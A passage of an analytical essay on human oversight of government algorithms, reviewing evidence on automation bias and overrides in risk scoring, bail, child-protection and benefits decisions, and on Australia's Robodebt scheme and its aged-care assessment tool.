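Judging first did not reliably protect the final decision either. Everyone could confirm or change the AI's rating. In the third case, 43 per cent of the people who had already given their own judgement got the right answer, compared with 34 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating, but 67 changed it to "medium". A log of overrides would record those 67 as disagreeing with the AI, even though its wrong advice had probably influenced many of them.

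The experiment imitated RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials defer to it blindly, because most prisoners may get low ratings that nobody would dispute, and closer supervision may prevent some of the predicted crimes. Still, it would be surprising if officials who judged each case for themselves agreed with such a tool so often.

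### Changing advice without better information

People can also make decisions worse by interfering too much. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, about half of them students at a technical university in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and chose to receive a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were about equally accurate. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

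Being able to adjust the model's recommendation made people more willing to use it. They chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they could not change its output and 7 percentage points more often when they could. But their adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

These participants changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they did not focus on the ones that most needed correcting. They adjusted 60 per cent of the recommendations with the largest errors and 64 per cent of the rest, and they made smaller changes to those with the largest errors.

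This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the participants saw only the facts that the model had already used and never learned how accurate their earlier predictions had been. Nothing on the screen would have shown them that a student had done unusually well for someone with her profile. An officer who has only the score and the form that produced it is in a similar position, so the officer's overrides can add little except noise. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a social worker who has visited the family.

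### Overrides that favour some groups

A human may change some people's results much more often than others', and an average error rate can fail to show this. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, with 2,854 participants in total. Participants imagined they were school board members deciding which teachers' contracts to renew. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a numerical prediction of the teacher's performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

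Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment were even less likely to follow it. They may have been wary because the experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that considered nationality to flag people claiming childcare benefits.

The second experiment varied the name of the teacher with the lowest predicted performance. Participants were more likely to act on the low number if the teacher's name was traditionally Moroccan than if it was traditionally Dutch. This is *selective adherence*, following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. It happened with both the expert's number and the algorithm's, so it is a bias in how people use advice in general.

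Judges seem to do something similar. In Kentucky, a risk score recommended bail conditions, and Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override its recommendation with harsher conditions for black defendants than for similar white ones. One reason was that judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants benefited more from lenient ones. The other was that individual judges departed from the recommendations more often for moderate-risk black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

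Suppose software recommends releasing 1,000 black and 1,000 white defendants without cash bail, and their records are identical. If judges override it and require bail for 150 of the black defendants and 100 of the white ones, 50 more black defendants than white ones have to find money or stay in jail. An audit of the software alone would show that it treated the two groups equally.

### Staff who noticed faulty scores

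The best evidence that people can correct software comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It uses public records to estimate whether a child will later enter care or be the subject of another report, and displays a score from 1 to 20. If the score for entering care is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

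The county later discovered that a technical fault had put wrong information into the model, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

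Unlike the participants in Zurich, staff had information that could make them doubt a score. They had heard the caller's account and could look at many of the underlying records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, notes that staff used their experience and outside information to have some cases investigated despite low scores.

But a "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model would have shown with the right data. The study shows that staff could often tell when a score had been miscalculated, but not that they could tell when a correctly calculated score was a bad guide to a child's safety, which is harder and matters more. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones.

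De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial and social disparities in these decisions. A later study of the same county, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), compared the staff's decisions with those the tool alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of black and white children whose cases led to an investigation was 9 per cent with staff deciding and would have been 20 per cent with the tool alone. Both findings can be true if relying on the score alone would have widened disparities and staff kept them at roughly their earlier level.

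A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. If the public records exaggerate the risk to black children, because poorer families have more contact with public services and so leave more records, staff were right to discount some high scores. But if some of those children were in real danger, discounting their scores left them unprotected. Researchers would need to know what happened to the children to tell how often each occurred, and even then it would be difficult, because an investigation can change what happens.

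### Judges and risk scores

American courts have used risk scores for years to help decide who should wait for trial in jail. The first randomised field trial of such a score, by Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on nine factors, in only some of them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw it followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but were not significantly more or less accurate about who would reoffend than judges who did not see it. The result was similar for men and women and for different racial groups.

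The trial compared judges who had the score with judges who did not, so it can't show whether human control makes a difference. A separate analysis of the same setting, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, compared judges deciding alone with the score's recommendations. The recommendations were wrong more often, mainly because they called for cash bail when it was unnecessary, so having a judge decide was valuable in that court even though the score didn't help the judges.

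Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated the effects of letting it decide instead of judges. They estimated that it could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime, while reducing racial disparities. The judges had released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so high-risk defendants arrested for minor offences often went free.

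These estimates depend on what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, which nobody can observe. Courts assign cases at random to stricter and more lenient judges, and Kleinberg and colleagues used this to address part of the problem. The most lenient judges released many defendants of a kind that the strictest would have jailed, and their behavior after release could be observed. The researchers had to make assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

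Judges also differ in how well they override the algorithm, and an agency that looked only at the average override would miss this. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult, and they seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

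Courts show little sign of the blind deference that the Catalan figures suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override algorithms, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool fell over time. This may be partly because judges are independent and used to disagreeing with people. Snow's interviews in *From satisficing to artificing* also suggest that front-line officials rarely defer to algorithms and usually combine their output with their own judgement. But interviews are a weak test of automation bias, because few people who follow a machine without thinking would describe themselves that way.

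### Does a warning about bias help?

If people knew which way a tool was biased, they might correct for it. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 Americans who had no special expertise. Each decided whether to grant parole to people based on real criminal histories under three conditions: without help, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was against one ethnic group. The order of the conditions varied between participants.

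Accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent throughout. But the average difference between a participant's accuracy for black and for white candidates fell from 27 percentage points without help to 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart. The difference between men and women shrank similarly. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer.

This conclusion is doubtful because participants made 8 decisions without help, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who judges four black and four white candidates has a gap of 25 points if she gets one more of the white candidates right. Even if participants were unbiased and right 60 per cent of the time, chance would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. The reported gaps are about the same size or smaller. The researchers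 say that a simulation before the experiment found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but the results are so close to what chance would produce that the experiment can't show that the charts reduced bias.

The share of parole refusals that were correct also rose, from an average of 45 per cent without help to 63 per cent with the chart. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so people who were right 60 per cent of the time must have been right in more than half of their combined refusals. The 45 per cent figure is probably lower because it averages the rates of participants who each refused only a few people.

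The AI in this experiment was also imaginary, and a random-number generator had produced the charts. The AI recommended refusal equally often for people who had and had not reoffended, so following it was no better than tossing a coin. A real tool with a known bias would give people something to correct. A larger experiment, with the same number of decisions in each condition, would test the question better.

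### Old scores and new software

Nearly all the field evidence comes from scores that predate language models. The Allegheny findings concern a tool from 2016, and most tools in criminal courts are simple points systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real use of more advanced machine learning in predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The studies therefore show how people responded to earlier scoring tools, but they don't provide values of *e*, *c* and *f* for an agency whose software reads the whole file and drafts a decision.

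Newer software could make human review either more or less useful. The officer in the warehouse worker's disability case can check a draft against his psychiatrist's letter, which she can't do with a bare score of 22 per cent. But a fluent explanation may persuade her to accept a wrong result. Some of her advantage over older tools came from reading documents that they could not use. If the newer software can use the letter too, her remaining advantage comes mostly from talking to him or his doctor. An agency that cuts those conversations to save time therefore removes much of her ability to improve on the software.

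If better software makes fewer errors, the officers need a higher ratio of good to bad overrides, but *c* could fall because the remaining errors may be unusual and hard to spot. An officer who has accepted 500 correct drafts in a row also has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) warn in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector, that automation bias tends to get worse as automation improves.

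### Can oversight do more harm than good?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, examined 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that they have two flaws. First, people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising a bad recommendation and correcting for bias. Second, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt software they could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that built the software can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

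The evidence supports part of this argument. Selective adherence is a particular problem for a policy that relies on humans to remove bias. But the Allegheny staff noticed faulty scores, and the judges in the randomised trial were more accurate than the score's recommendations. The claim about legitimacy is also hard to test, because it depends on whether an agency would have abandoned its software if it could not have promised human oversight. Some agencies would probably have used the software anyway, without human oversight.

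Defenders of oversight can reply that most failures come from poor design. An official with ninety seconds, no training and no information beyond the score is bound to do badly, and that is little evidence of how an official with time, training, independent information and the authority to disagree would do. The reply is reasonable, but the evidence for these four remedies is uneven.

The strongest evidence is for independent information, because the Allegheny staff and the better judges had it and the participants in Zurich did not. People need time to use that information, though time may not help someone who has none. Authority matters most when disagreeing has bad consequences for the person who does it. The Allegheny staff departed from faulty scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, but that requirement might stop someone whose manager treats every override as a mistake.

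Training is popular but less promising than it seems, because Zerilli and colleagues report that automation bias affects experts as much as novices, even after rigorous training. They are more hopeful about making people answer for their decisions and about warning judges that a tool is often wrong. Such warnings seem to have helped in simulated trials. Another method is *cognitive forcing*, which means designing software to make people think, for example by having them record a judgement before they see the recommendation. Users tend to dislike it, and in the Spanish experiment it did not reliably improve the final decision.

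Zerilli and colleagues also recommend dividing the work so that software and people each do what they do better. Where software is clearly better, they would stop people from interfering with its output. In the disability case, this could mean the split that Finnish law allows, in which an officer judges the man's ability to work and software handles the contributions. This would prevent the officer from changing correct sums, but she would still need a way to stop the process if the software had used another man's record.

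Evidence from bail decisions gives some support for such a division. Ashesh Rambachan used the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues and found that results improved when a model decided only where judges made systematic mistakes. The effects of replacing judges everywhere were less clear and depended on how one weighed jailing people unnecessarily against releasing people who would go on to offend.

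Green still wants software to be supervised, but he proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that its plan for human oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the agency's justification. This is compatible with the defenders' reply, because if good design makes oversight work, an agency that has designed its oversight well should be able to show that it works.

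Proving that review improves accuracy takes a large test. Adding errors to an officer's files measures how many she catches, but not how many correct results she overturns. In the benefits example, her overrides do more good than harm only if she overturns fewer than about 0.8 per cent of the correct results. If officers overturned 10 of 1,000 correct results in a test, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent, so the agency still wouldn't know whether review helped. It would need well over 10,000 cases with known answers. Few agencies have that many, because deciding the right answer is often the hardest part of the job. A smaller test could still identify officers who catch almost no errors.

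### When deference becomes unlawful

An official who always follows the software may be breaking the law as well as missing mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues argue that an official who relies on software uncritically probably fetters the discretion Parliament gave her, or improperly hands it to the company that designed the software. Kazim and Tomlinson add that English courts could find that she ignored a relevant consideration or did not inquire enough into the facts. They wrote in 2023 that courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

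Some of these cases would be simple. If the officer refuses the warehouse worker's claim without considering his psychiatrist's letter, his lawyer can point to the letter, and the court doesn't need to decide whether she ignored it because of the software. Proving that a whole office defers too much is much harder. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a tool that sorts cases by risk and officials who refuse everyone it rates as high risk. This could mean that the officials follow the tool blindly or that the tool is accurate. A court would need detailed data on how often officials departed from the tool and in which cases, and governments often don't collect or publish such data.

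The formula measures whether an official's overrides reduce errors on average, but a court reviewing a discretionary decision mainly asks whether she considered the case properly. An officer who thinks carefully about every file may therefore act lawfully in each case even if her overrides cause more errors than they correct, while accepting every recommendation may be unlawful even if it means her office makes fewer mistakes.

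Suppose an officer has seen good evidence that her overrides usually make decisions worse, and decides to follow the software unless a claimant gives her a reason to think his case is different. She would be more accurate than before and would probably not have fettered her discretion, because she would still be willing to consider exceptions. But she would need to read what claimants send her and have enough time to recognise an exception.

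## Is it enough to let people appeal to a human afterwards?

If officers overturn correct results as well as wrong ones, an agency might do better to let software decide every claim and have a human reconsider a case only when the person affected asks. This *review after the decision* costs far less than checking every result, and it may also make better use of the officers.

Suppose the benefits agency's software refuses 40,000 claims, 1,500 of them wrongly, and that 40 per cent of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, as do 5 per cent of the others. Officers then see 2,525 files, of which 600, nearly a quarter, contain a mistake. If they checked all 40,000 refusals, fewer than 4 per cent of the files would contain one. To remove more errors than they add, officers who check every refusal must be about 26 times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one, while officers who hear only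 appeals need to be a little over three times as likely. Claimants who appeal may also bring evidence that the software never had.

That argument is strong, but 900 wrongly refused people still get nothing. Whether appeals are enough depends largely on who those people are and on what happens to the other 600 while they wait.

### Three rights under one name

*The right to human decision* distinguishes three rights that people mean by the phrase: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and, most demanding, a right to exclude machines altogether from certain kinds of decisions.

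If the warehouse worker with the damaged spine can only contest the decision, he is refused first and meets a human later. If he can opt out, an officer handles his claim from the start, but he has to know that software is involved and guess that a human would treat him better. The agency could also let the queue for an officer grow so long that only people with savings can afford to wait. If the law excludes machines, an officer decides his claim whether or not he knows to ask, but he can't choose the software even if the officers in his town are notoriously harsh.

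The government guidelines that the paper surveys call for review by a human with final authority, so a government that endorses a "right to human decision" may have promised only an appeal.

The paper also warns that the line between a human decision and an AI one is not always clear, and that hybrid arrangements will blur it further. This could easily happen in appeals. A reviewer might read a software-written summary of the file, then sign a reply that software drafted. If the summary omits the psychiatrist's letter, the human review leaves the worker no better off.

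### What a review needs

To appeal, a person has to know that a decision was made, how to contest it and by when, and they need reasons they can use. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice considered what those reasons must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a poor result in an automated credit check. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had run the check, how it had reached the result, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy.

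The Court held that the GDPR entitles the person to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, which must let them understand which of their data the company used and how. A mathematical formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people would not understand either. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The Court linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision, because people can't effectively contest a result they don't understand.

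Knowing what would have changed the result helps someone get a different answer next time, but it may not show that this answer was wrong. Suppose the worker learns that he would have qualified if he could sit for less than two hours a day. He can do little with this until he also learns that his file records six hours. Then he can point to his doctor's report, which gives one hour. A good letter includes both the two-hour limit and the recorded figure, and he gets the recorded figure through the duty to identify the data.

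The reviewer must also be able to act on the appellant's answer, so she needs the power to consider new facts and substitute her own decision. If she can only run the same program on the same data, she will get the same result. South Africa's grant applicants have a version of this problem, because they can appeal but can't submit new evidence.

Waiting for a review also does more harm to the worker, who can't go three months without an income, than to a customer who has to do without a €10 phone contract. When an agency wants to stop a payment or collect a debt, the simple remedy is to leave things as they are until the review is over, as *Goldberg* in effect required for welfare. A first-time applicant has no payment to continue, so the agency would have to pay him provisionally and try to get the money back if he lost. Few agencies will want to do that for everyone who appeals. New applicants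 therefore tend to get less protection than existing recipients, though they may be just as poor.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia ran a scheme, which critics named Robodebt, that accused people of owing money and largely left it to them to show that they didn't. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records typically showed only what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a year. The scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights, compared the average with the income the person had declared, and treated the difference as hidden income.

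Suppose a woman has no work for the first half of the year and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns $26,000 in those 13 fortnights, an average of $1,000 across the year's 26 fortnights. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. On the averaged figure, she should have received only $50 a fortnight instead of $500. The scheme would bill her for $450 times 13, or $5,850, although she owes nothing.

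The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people mostly claim unemployment benefits because they have stopped earning, so it was bound to give wrong answers for a great many of the people it was used on.

The benefits agency had the power to demand payroll records from employers, and its staff used to check discrepancies this way. Under Robodebt, it asked recipients to explain the discrepancies instead, which could mean finding payslips from five or more years earlier. If they sent nothing, the agency used the average. Deanna Amato, a Melbourne woman, first learned of her alleged debt of about $2,750 when the government took her tax refund. After she sued, the agency recalculated the debt as $1.48.

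People could ask for a review and then go to a tribunal, and some of them won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that income averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish rulings of that kind, and the agency went on averaging everyone else's income for more than two and a half years. When the class action settled, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at $1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered money from about 381,000 of them, or 88 per cent.

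The appeals worked in the sense that a competent human with enough power examined the method and rejected it. But they did almost nothing for the people who never appealed, because the agency treated each defeat as applying only to the claimant who had won.

A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in 2023, and two of its recommendations concern automation in general. According to EconoTimes, the first was to provide a clear way to seek review, explanations in plain language and public access to the business rules and algorithms. The second was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions, which would probably have done more to stop Robodebt. An auditor could have taken a few hundred files, compared the averages with real payslips and found the fault within weeks, without waiting for a complaint.

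The Commission also looked at people who are poorly placed to complain. The benefits agency marks the files of people it considers vulnerable. According to the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a table of the recommendations and the official responses, the Commission recommended that the agency end any automatic expiry of these markers and that staff contact the person before removing one.

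### An assessor who can't change the answer

Australia's aged-care tool, the *Integrated Assessment Tool*, looks like an improvement on this, because a trained assessor visits or telephones each person and records their health, mobility and circumstances. One algorithm then assigns a funding classification, and another sets their priority for Support at Home, the programme that pays for care in people's own homes. None of this needs modern AI. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the classification algorithm as rules-based.

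Assessors lost the power to override either result on 1 November 2025. It emerged at a Senate hearing that the government had decided this in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Early official guidance had promised assessors an override, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, and the department consulted neither care providers nor consumer advocates before removing it. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal emails released under freedom of information law, includes a message with the subject "Dot points on override" dated 14 October 2025, 18 days before the change.

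At the hearing Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for, if they couldn't override the tool and their written observations didn't affect its result. The gist of the reply was that they were there to run it. A kinder answer would be that a trained assessor notices when a man who says he cooks for himself has nothing in the fridge, and can record this under the question about meals. But if she notices something that fits none of the questions, it can't affect his funding, however worrying she finds it.

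The legal basis is also disputed. Senator Paul Scarr traced the ban on overriding the tool to page 37 of a user guide for assessors and found that the rule cited there didn't mention overriding (Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*). The Commonwealth Ombudsman later took the view that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. Both can be right, because an official needs a legal power to override a decision, and a rule that doesn't mention overriding neither forbids it nor grants that power. Scarr's underlying complaint is that nobody told Parliament about the restriction, even though his own committee had examined the rules.

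### Who asked for a review

An older person who disagrees can only request a review. People made 989 requests in the five months from 1 November 2025, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a web page by David Batt, an opposition member of parliament. There were 170 requests in all of 2024–25, under the earlier system, so the monthly rate rose to about 14 times what it had been.

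That can't all be put down to the loss of the override, because the funding programme and its charges changed on the same day and the tool was soon in the news. Liao gives the outcomes as they stood in early June 2026, when the department had finalised 606 of the requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
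| Finalised, outcome not given | 65 |
| Not finalised | 383 |

The four published outcomes add up to 541 cases, which leaves 65 unexplained. Reviewers affirmed or changed the decision in only 224 cases, and they changed it in 59 per cent of those, which reflects poorly on the original decisions, at least in those cases.

Nearly as many people withdrew as got an answer of either kind. Some may have obtained a new assessment and lost interest in the old one. Others may have given up, gone into a nursing home or died. The totals don't show how many did each. The 383 people still waiting in June had all applied by about the end of March, so even the most recent applicants had already waited two months.

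They had probably waited before that too. The ANAO reports that in October 2025, before the override ended, about 113,150 people were in the queue for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists long waits and flaws in the tool among the features of the programme that are "all too often accelerating decline". It also lists co-payments and rising prices, so the tool is only part of the problem. But winning a review later does little for someone who broke a hip because nobody came to help her shower.

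People with motor neurone disease are the extreme case, because they can lose the ability to walk, speak or swallow within months. The tool repeatedly underestimated how urgent their needs were, and in June 2026 the government gave them a priority pathway. That was right for them, but fixing the system this way is slow. Each rare, fast-moving illness will need its own exception, and the department will find out which ones only after failing patients who have them. An assessor with the power to override the tool could have acted for the first such patient without waiting for an exception.

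### Restoring the override

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the power, with only the governing Labor party opposed (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The Greens, the conservative Coalition and Pocock, an independent, sponsored the bill. In *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), the Greens say the tool consistently underassesses people's needs.

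Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underrated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to be more transparent about the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a backdated reassessment. The reassessment provision deals with part of what went wrong in Robodebt, because people who had not appealed in time would get another chance, though they would still have to ask for it.

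On this description, assessors could override a classification only to raise it. Canada's visa system places a similar limit on the software instead, which can only approve applications, leaving refusals to officers. Allowing only upward overrides protects every individual from an ungenerous assessor, but it also means that every override costs money, which is the government's main objection.

The department's position is that funds for aged care are limited and that a standard method shares them out consistently and equitably. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* places the tool in a line of Australian systems promoted as more consistent, efficient and fair than fallible human judgement. The case for such systems has some merit. If one assessor is lenient and another strict, two people with the same arthritis will get different amounts of help. And if the budget is fixed, an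 upgrade for one person means a longer wait for someone the lenient assessor never meets.

The minister, Sam Rae, said that the bill would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and lengthen waits by about five months. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. The cost estimate is also hard to reconcile with Rae's statement that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and $6 billion spread over 200,000 people would be $30,000 each. Both claims can be true only if the bill's cost builds up over many years, or if assessors would raise the funding of many people whom the tool had classified correctly. The second possibility is a serious worry about human judgement, and a trial in a few regions would test it fairly cheaply.

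The argument from consistency also applies to reviews on request. It counts against overrides because they favour people who get a sympathetic assessor, but getting a review can also depend on luck, such as having a persistent daughter who will ask for one. A government that bans overrides but offers reviews on request therefore still lets luck affect outcomes.

Rae offered a narrower solution on the morning of the Senate vote. The *delegate*, the official who signs off an assessment, can already return it to the assessor if it contains an error. Under the new plan, the delegate could also refer a difficult case to the head of the department, who would have discretion over the result. If delegates referred even 1 per cent of 200,000 assessments a year, the head would receive 2,000 cases, or eight every working day. The head could not review so many personally, so the plan will depend on whether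 other officials may exercise the power and how strictly they define a difficult case. Craig Gear, who runs the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the plan a step in the right direction. He wanted to know how people could appeal and how the process would deal with needs that change.

The bill had still not changed the law by 26 October, when the Ombudsman published the report finding that the system was unreasonably administered. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation. The Ombudsman wrote that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce anyone's result.

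The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let delegates substitute a decision when the outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its own escalation process. Besides the exceptional-circumstances route planned for January 2027, the government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets classifications and priorities, due in the first half of that year.

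The Senate is also examining the wider programme. The Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) lists the inquiry's terms, which include whether people can get the services they need to live safely at home, and the effects on hospitals and nursing homes. The committee's reporting date was 24 November 2026.

### How often is the tool wrong?

The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so its accuracy is unknown. The finding of unreasonable administration concerns how the department ran the system, and would stand even if the algorithm turned out to be fairly accurate.

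The department cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 completed assessments that it used to adjust the classification algorithm. Batt's page says the tool was released without a trial. The Ombudsman helps reconcile these accounts by noting that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Nobody had tried out the arrangement people got, with the final algorithm and no override.

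The critics' figures are no better as a measure of accuracy. Ageing Australia says it has given the government more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes, but it represents care providers, who earn more when classifications are higher, and a collection of bad cases can't yield an error rate anyway. The reviews can't yield one either. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace, there were about 83,000 in those five months, and roughly 1.2 per cent led to a review request. The 132 successful reviews would be compatible with an error rate of 1 per cent, which is 830 people, or of 15 per cent, which is more than 12,000.

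Another article in Aged Care Insite argues that errors compound because the tool combines 11 separate validated instruments, each with its own error rate. If each instrument were wrong 3 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, at least one would be wrong in about 28 per cent of assessments. That figure overstates the danger, since many such errors would be too small to change a person's funding class and some would cancel out. The article's stronger point is that there are no studies of how well these integrated assessments predict the services people go on to need, so the department can answer complaints only by saying it is confident in the tool.

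As a better test, the independent review could commission experienced clinicians to reassess 1,000 people chosen at random, without seeing the tool's result. The clinicians would disagree with each other in some cases, which would also show how much inconsistency overrides are likely to bring.

Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel, has compared the tool to Robodebt. The tool is much less bad in most respects, because it works from an interview instead of a false assumption about income, it doesn't invent debts, and no court has found it unlawful. But in both cases, the people running the system heard about its errors mainly from those who had the energy to object, and could mistake everyone else's silence for satisfaction.

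### Errors that an appeal can repair

An appeal corrects a mistake only if the person notices it, contests it and persuades the reviewer. If 60 per cent of those wrongly refused notice that something is wrong, half of them appeal, and reviewers correct 80 per cent of the mistakes they see, then 24 per cent get what they were owed. Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 30 per cent. Most of the uncorrected mistakes never reach a reviewer, but agencies that want to improve their appeals usually start with the review itself.

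The driver with the parking fine is well placed to appeal. She knows when she came back to her car, she can object on a website in ten minutes, and if she wins she gets her £70 back. It would be a waste to have an officer look at every photograph first. The warehouse worker knows that he is ill, but not that his psychiatrist's letter never reached the file, and he may lose his flat before anyone finds it. The older woman waiting for home care is the worst placed of the three. She doesn't know what classification someone with her needs should get, and if she has dementia, she may not be able to follow the decision letter.

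In her case, the chance of an error and the ability to contest it may be linked. The article on the tool's 11 instruments suggests that the tool may underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs. If so, the people whose needs it underestimates are disproportionately those who won't ask for a review, and the department could monitor its review figures for years without noticing them.

Even a healthy person cannot detect some errors. Australians who lost their benefits under the Targeted Compliance Framework would have had no way to know that someone should first have considered whether to cancel those benefits.

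Agencies can fix some of these problems without giving up automated first decisions. They can pay for advocates, accept appeals by telephone or from a neighbour, and keep existing payments going until the review ends. They can also have officers re-examine a random sample of uncontested results. When a reviewer finds a fault in a rule, the agency can reopen every case the rule decided. This last measure would have ended Robodebt in 2017, and an agency spends nothing on it unless a reviewer finds a fault.

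The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) calls human oversight essential along with transparency and review, so it doesn't treat any of them as a replacement for another. Providing oversight as well as review costs more, and the usual argument for relying on appeals is that officers don't have to read every file. Their time is valuable when 113,150 people are waiting for an assessment. But in Australian aged care, the government has already paid an assessor to visit the woman, go through the questions and form an opinion about what she needs. Letting that opinion affect the decision would take a few more minutes, plus the cost of any extra care.
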